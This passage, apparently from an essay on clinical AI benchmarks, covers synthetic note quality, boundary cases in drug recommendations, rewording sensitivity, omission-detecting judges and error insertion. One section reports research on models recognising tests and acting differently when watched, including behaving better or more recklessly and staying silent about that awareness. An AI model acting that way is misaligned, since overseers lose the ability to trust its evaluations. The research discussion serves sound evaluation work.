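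Language models introduce errors of their own, but these are a poor substitute for the errors in real notes, where an intern in a hurry is more likely to leave yesterday's "No new imaging" in today's note. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small models rephrase real notes from the MIMIC databases. In a small sample, Llama's versions kept 59% of the original facts and Mistral's kept 81%. The models sometimes invented names and dates, or mistook a blood pressure for a breathing rate.

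Builders of a generated benchmark can check it directly by comparing the notes in its charts with the tables, as the EHRCon annotators did with real charts. The annotators found that 28% of the entries they checked were inconsistent. If the rate in the generated charts is close to zero, they are missing most of the inconsistency found in the real ones.

### Placing cases where the guidelines run out

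Invented cases are especially useful for testing models at a particular threshold. For *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for 100 imaginary patients with chronic kidney disease and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 fill in the details. Four other models then had to identify which kidney-protecting drugs each patient should have been taking but wasn't. Seventy-five patients were missing one or two drugs, and 25 were missing none.

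One of the drug classes, renin-angiotensin system inhibitors, lowers blood pressure and slows kidney damage. International guidelines recommend starting these drugs in many patients, but only while the kidneys' filtration rate is at least 15. Below 15, the guidelines make no graded recommendation for or against starting. Yeh and colleagues included 20 patients with rates below 15. Their own scoring rule, which they didn't give the models, counted the drug as missing for all 20.

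| Model | Missing drugs identified, all cases | Agreement with the study's rule in the 20 boundary cases | Missing drugs identified, without the boundary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 97% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 10% | 99% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 10% | 96% |

Nearly all of the difference between the models in the first column comes from 20 cases that have no agreed answer. The models didn't overlook the drug in these cases. They gave a reason all 48 times they didn't recommend it, so it would be wrong to conclude from the first column that DeepSeek overlooked a fifth of the missing drugs. GPT-5.4 recommended the drug for all 11 patients who were not on dialysis and for none of the nine who were. Gemini and DeepSeek also withheld it from most of the patients not on dialysis, citing risks such as high potassium. Yeh and colleagues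 treat these as different policies and warn against reading low agreement with their rule as low safety.

Such a clear picture would be hard to get from hospital charts, because few patients fall just beyond this threshold with every relevant value on file and no other reason to avoid the drug.

The near-perfect scores on the other two drug classes are less impressive, because the prompt gave the models the thresholds for both. The cases also don't test how well a model handles poor records. Every vignette was complete and described a single point in time, and Yeh and colleagues write that such cases "cannot show how models behave with real documentation". For example, no patient's potassium result was missing, so the study can't show whether a model would ask for a missing result before recommending a drug that can raise potassium.

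The study also shows that an author doesn't always know what is in a generated case. Three vignettes listed obesity for patients whose recorded weight and height didn't fit it, a contradiction nobody had planned. One investigator also wrote both the rules and the reference answers, and supported the answers for dialysis patients with two trials that had excluded such patients. Writing the answer first removes doubt about what happened to the patient, but the author can still be wrong about the right treatment.

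### Changing the wording but not the verdict

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used rewritten cases to test whether how a patient describes a problem affects a model's advice. GPT-4o produced up to four versions of each case. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, and two made the patient sound more emphatic or less certain. The changes were often tiny. For example, the emphatic version of a post about arm pain after sneezing differed from the original by the word "really".

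Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient should manage at home, whether a clinician should see the patient in person, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Three physicians also read each version in the physician part of the study, and no physician saw two versions of the same case.

When a model changes its answer after a case is rewritten, it may be reacting to the wording, the rewriting may have changed the medical content, or the case may have been borderline enough that either answer was defensible. To tell these apart, Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same for both versions, then recalculated each model's accuracy on both versions of those cases.

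On the question about managing at home, Qwen2.5-32B still fell from 78.5% to 67.1% when the patient sounded more emphatic. Both figures cover the same cases with the same reference answers, so the drop can't come from a change in what physicians thought was right. The averages over all questions and rewrites show how much models differ:

| Reader | Change in accuracy after rewording, in points |
|---|---|
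| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

MedGemma was stable partly because it had the lowest accuracy to begin with. Much stronger models have replaced all five, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

The filter removed 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. Some of these probably hadn't changed in meaning, because different physicians read the two versions and would sometimes have disagreed even about identical text. The cases left are therefore mostly clear ones, on which models should be more consistent, so the remaining drop is probably an underestimate.

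Gourabathina and colleagues point out that an unchanged verdict also doesn't prove that two versions are medically equivalent. A rewrite could turn a unanimous panel into a two-to-one split without changing the majority. Keeping only cases with unanimous verdicts on both versions would be stricter. Including a rewrite that keeps the original tone would also help show how often rewording alone changes a model's answer.

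The same filter would work for comparing messy charts with tidy ones. One group of clinicians could read the bleeding man's original chart and another a clean summary of it. If both groups reach the same conclusion and a model gets only the summary right, the model had trouble with the presentation. If the clinicians' conclusions differ too, either the messy chart has made the case itself uncertain or the summary has left something out.

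### From written dialogue to recorded speech

A method that works on invented material can fail on real speech. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied whether a second model can notice what is missing from a clinical note drafted by an AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation. This required a reliable list of the facts in each consultation, so they had a model extract one from the transcript and then ran three more model checks for serious mistakes.

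On one set of dialogues that the team had written, the checks rejected 10% of the lists. On 57 recorded consultations between British clinicians and actors playing patients, they rejected a third. The extraction model had turned garbled audio into confident facts, for example, and had padded the lists with small talk. The team then made three corrections:

| Version of the method | Recorded consultations lost |
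|---|---|
| Original instructions | 19 of 57 (33%) |
| Instructions rewritten to deal with the faults | 13 (23%) |
| Heading from the actor's instruction card removed from the input | 11 (19%) |
| Disputed entries deleted instead of rejecting the whole list | 4 (7%) |

The last step makes the improvement look larger than it was, because it saved seven lists by removing the disputed claims without improving the extraction itself. The consultations were also role-played, so recordings of real patients could cause further problems.

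The same study contains a good argument for constructed answers. The recorded consultations came with clinicians' notes, and benchmark builders often use such notes as the answer key. A model compared 53 of these notes with the transcripts and found at least one discrepancy that could affect care in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note. Although the check was strict and the notes were deliberately brief, using them as the answer key would have marked many correct statements wrong. Fox and colleagues instead corrected each note and made a copy with a single known error.

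These pairs showed that a judging model was worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones, a weakness that would be hard to measure with ordinary notes. The researchers checked how often the model scored the flawed copy lower than the repaired note, where guessing would be right half the time. Across eight judge setups, it did so 79% to 94% of the time when facts were added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when facts were missing.

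The pairs were much less useful for predicting how often a judge would flag notes in practice. The best single-prompt method flagged 37% of the constructed notes with a missing fact and 6% of the complete ones. With the same settings, on notes from three commercial scribes, it flagged 85% of the notes with missing facts and 44% of those a panel had cleared. The scribes' incomplete notes tended to lack several facts, while each incomplete constructed note lacked one. The team sells evaluation tools, so it has an interest in these methods, but it has published its benchmark and prompts.

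### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell an artificial test from ordinary use, which could undermine the results. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

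Part of this may have little to do with realism. Many of the test transcripts were short questions and answers, while the real ones included more coding sessions, so a model could tell them apart fairly well by the type of task. The style of the replies also mattered, since all the judges tended to rate conversations with Claude models as more real than those with GPT or Gemini models.

Asking a model whether something is a test also doesn't show that it would have considered the possibility unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoided this problem by examining internal activity, and found a signal that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, concludes that the term "evaluation awareness" covers several abilities and that safety claims should specify which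 one the researchers measured.

The most important question is whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of safety tests that check whether models behave as intended. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to this awareness changed the models' behaviour, which is better evidence of cause and effect.

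*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident involving an Anthropic model, explains why the bias can go in either direction. A model that believes the computers around it are simulated may act more recklessly than it would in reality, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual when it realises someone is testing its conduct. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, so its silence is little reassurance.

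This evidence comes mainly from safety tests and general benchmarks, and we have less reason to expect a model to change its behaviour when someone asks it for a diagnosis. It could still treat a tidy chart as an exam question in which every detail matters and one answer must be right. Doing so would raise its score on generated charts but cause errors on real ones. This may not happen, but a builder could test for it by telling the model that a generated chart comes from a hospital and checking whether its answers change.

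### Safety tests built from real use

Some developers have responded by building safety tests from records of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes replaying real conversations with a new model writing the replies, then counting how often it misbehaves. Because the conversations are a representative sample, the count estimates how common each kind of misbehaviour will be after release. The method generally did better than traditional tests and reduced test awareness. The paper still calls traditional tests crucial for stress-testing and rare risks, for which ordinary conversations contain too few examples.

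Replayed conversations aren't completely natural either, because they contain earlier replies from another model. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how real a conversation looked after they regenerated its last nine messages.

Tests can also be based on known failures. After incidents with a model that could work on its own for long periods, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into tests. It reports that better performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it strengthened other safeguards at the same time, so it's hard to know how much the tests contributed.

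A model can suspect that it is being tested because of the task, even when the setting is perfectly realistic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, used recordings of the institute's own coding sessions to separate suspicion caused by the setting from suspicion caused by the task. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, because people don't yet give models many of the most dangerous tasks. A set of hospital charts in which every patient has a one-in-1,000 emergency would have a similar problem, even if every chart were real.

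### Inserting errors at measured rates

A builder can combine the two approaches by starting with a patient whose facts are certain and adding the kinds of errors that researchers have counted in real records. Synthetic Hospital would be a good starting point, since its data are open and its answers don't depend on the finished text. Existing studies suggest how common the errors should be. Interns on surgical ward rounds left out 28% of the important points and recorded 4% wrongly, and 38% of the entries that EHRCon checked in discharge summaries were inconsistent with the tables. The rates should differ by type of note, as they do in hospitals.

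How errors spread matters as much as how often they occur. Suppose 5% of notes list an outdated drug. If the builder inserts these errors independently, at least two of a patient's three latest notes will be wrong only 0.7% of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). A model could then nearly always get the right drug by choosing the one that most of the notes list. If clinicians copy the list from note to note, all three notes will be wrong 5% of the time, and this method will fail in those cases. The builder should therefore insert the error once and copy it into later notes, as a clinician would.

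Removing a fact completely is hard. In the notes that Fox and colleagues repaired, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove a fact completely, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Someone therefore has to read each altered chart and confirm that the fact is gone. The reference answer may also have to change. If the builder deletes the only mention of the bleeding man's antibiotic, the right answer to "Which antibiotic was it?" becomes "It isn't in the chart".

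Inserting errors at their real rates produces few examples of the rare ones. It is more efficient to write plenty of charts with each kind of error and correct for this afterwards. If *rₖ* is the share of real charts in condition *k*, and *aₖ* is the model's accuracy on test charts in that condition, then

estimated accuracy in practice = Σ *rₖaₖ*

For example, a benchmark might have 100 charts in each of three conditions:

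| Condition of the chart | Share of real charts | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No error that affects the answer | 70% | 95% |
| An important fact is missing | 20% | 80% |
| An outdated entry has spread by copying | 10% | 50% |

The plain average is 75%, but the estimate for practice is 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 87.5%. Both are worth publishing along with the separate accuracies, so that a hospital where clinicians copy more text can recalculate the estimate with its own shares.

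The estimate is only right if inserted errors are as hard to handle as natural ones, and they may be easier. In Fox and colleagues' study, one judging model ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time when the team had added or altered a fact, but 83% of the time on an outside set of errors that physicians had curated. A builder can check for this difference by collecting a few dozen real charts with each kind of error and confirmed answers, then comparing the model's accuracy on the real and artificial cases.

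A benchmark builder can also start from a real chart and change one thing. Once the pharmacy has confirmed that the bleeding man took warfarin, the builder can make one copy of his chart with the medication list corrected and another with the antibiotic named, leaving everything else unchanged. If a model gets the drug right only in the first copy, the outdated list caused the error.
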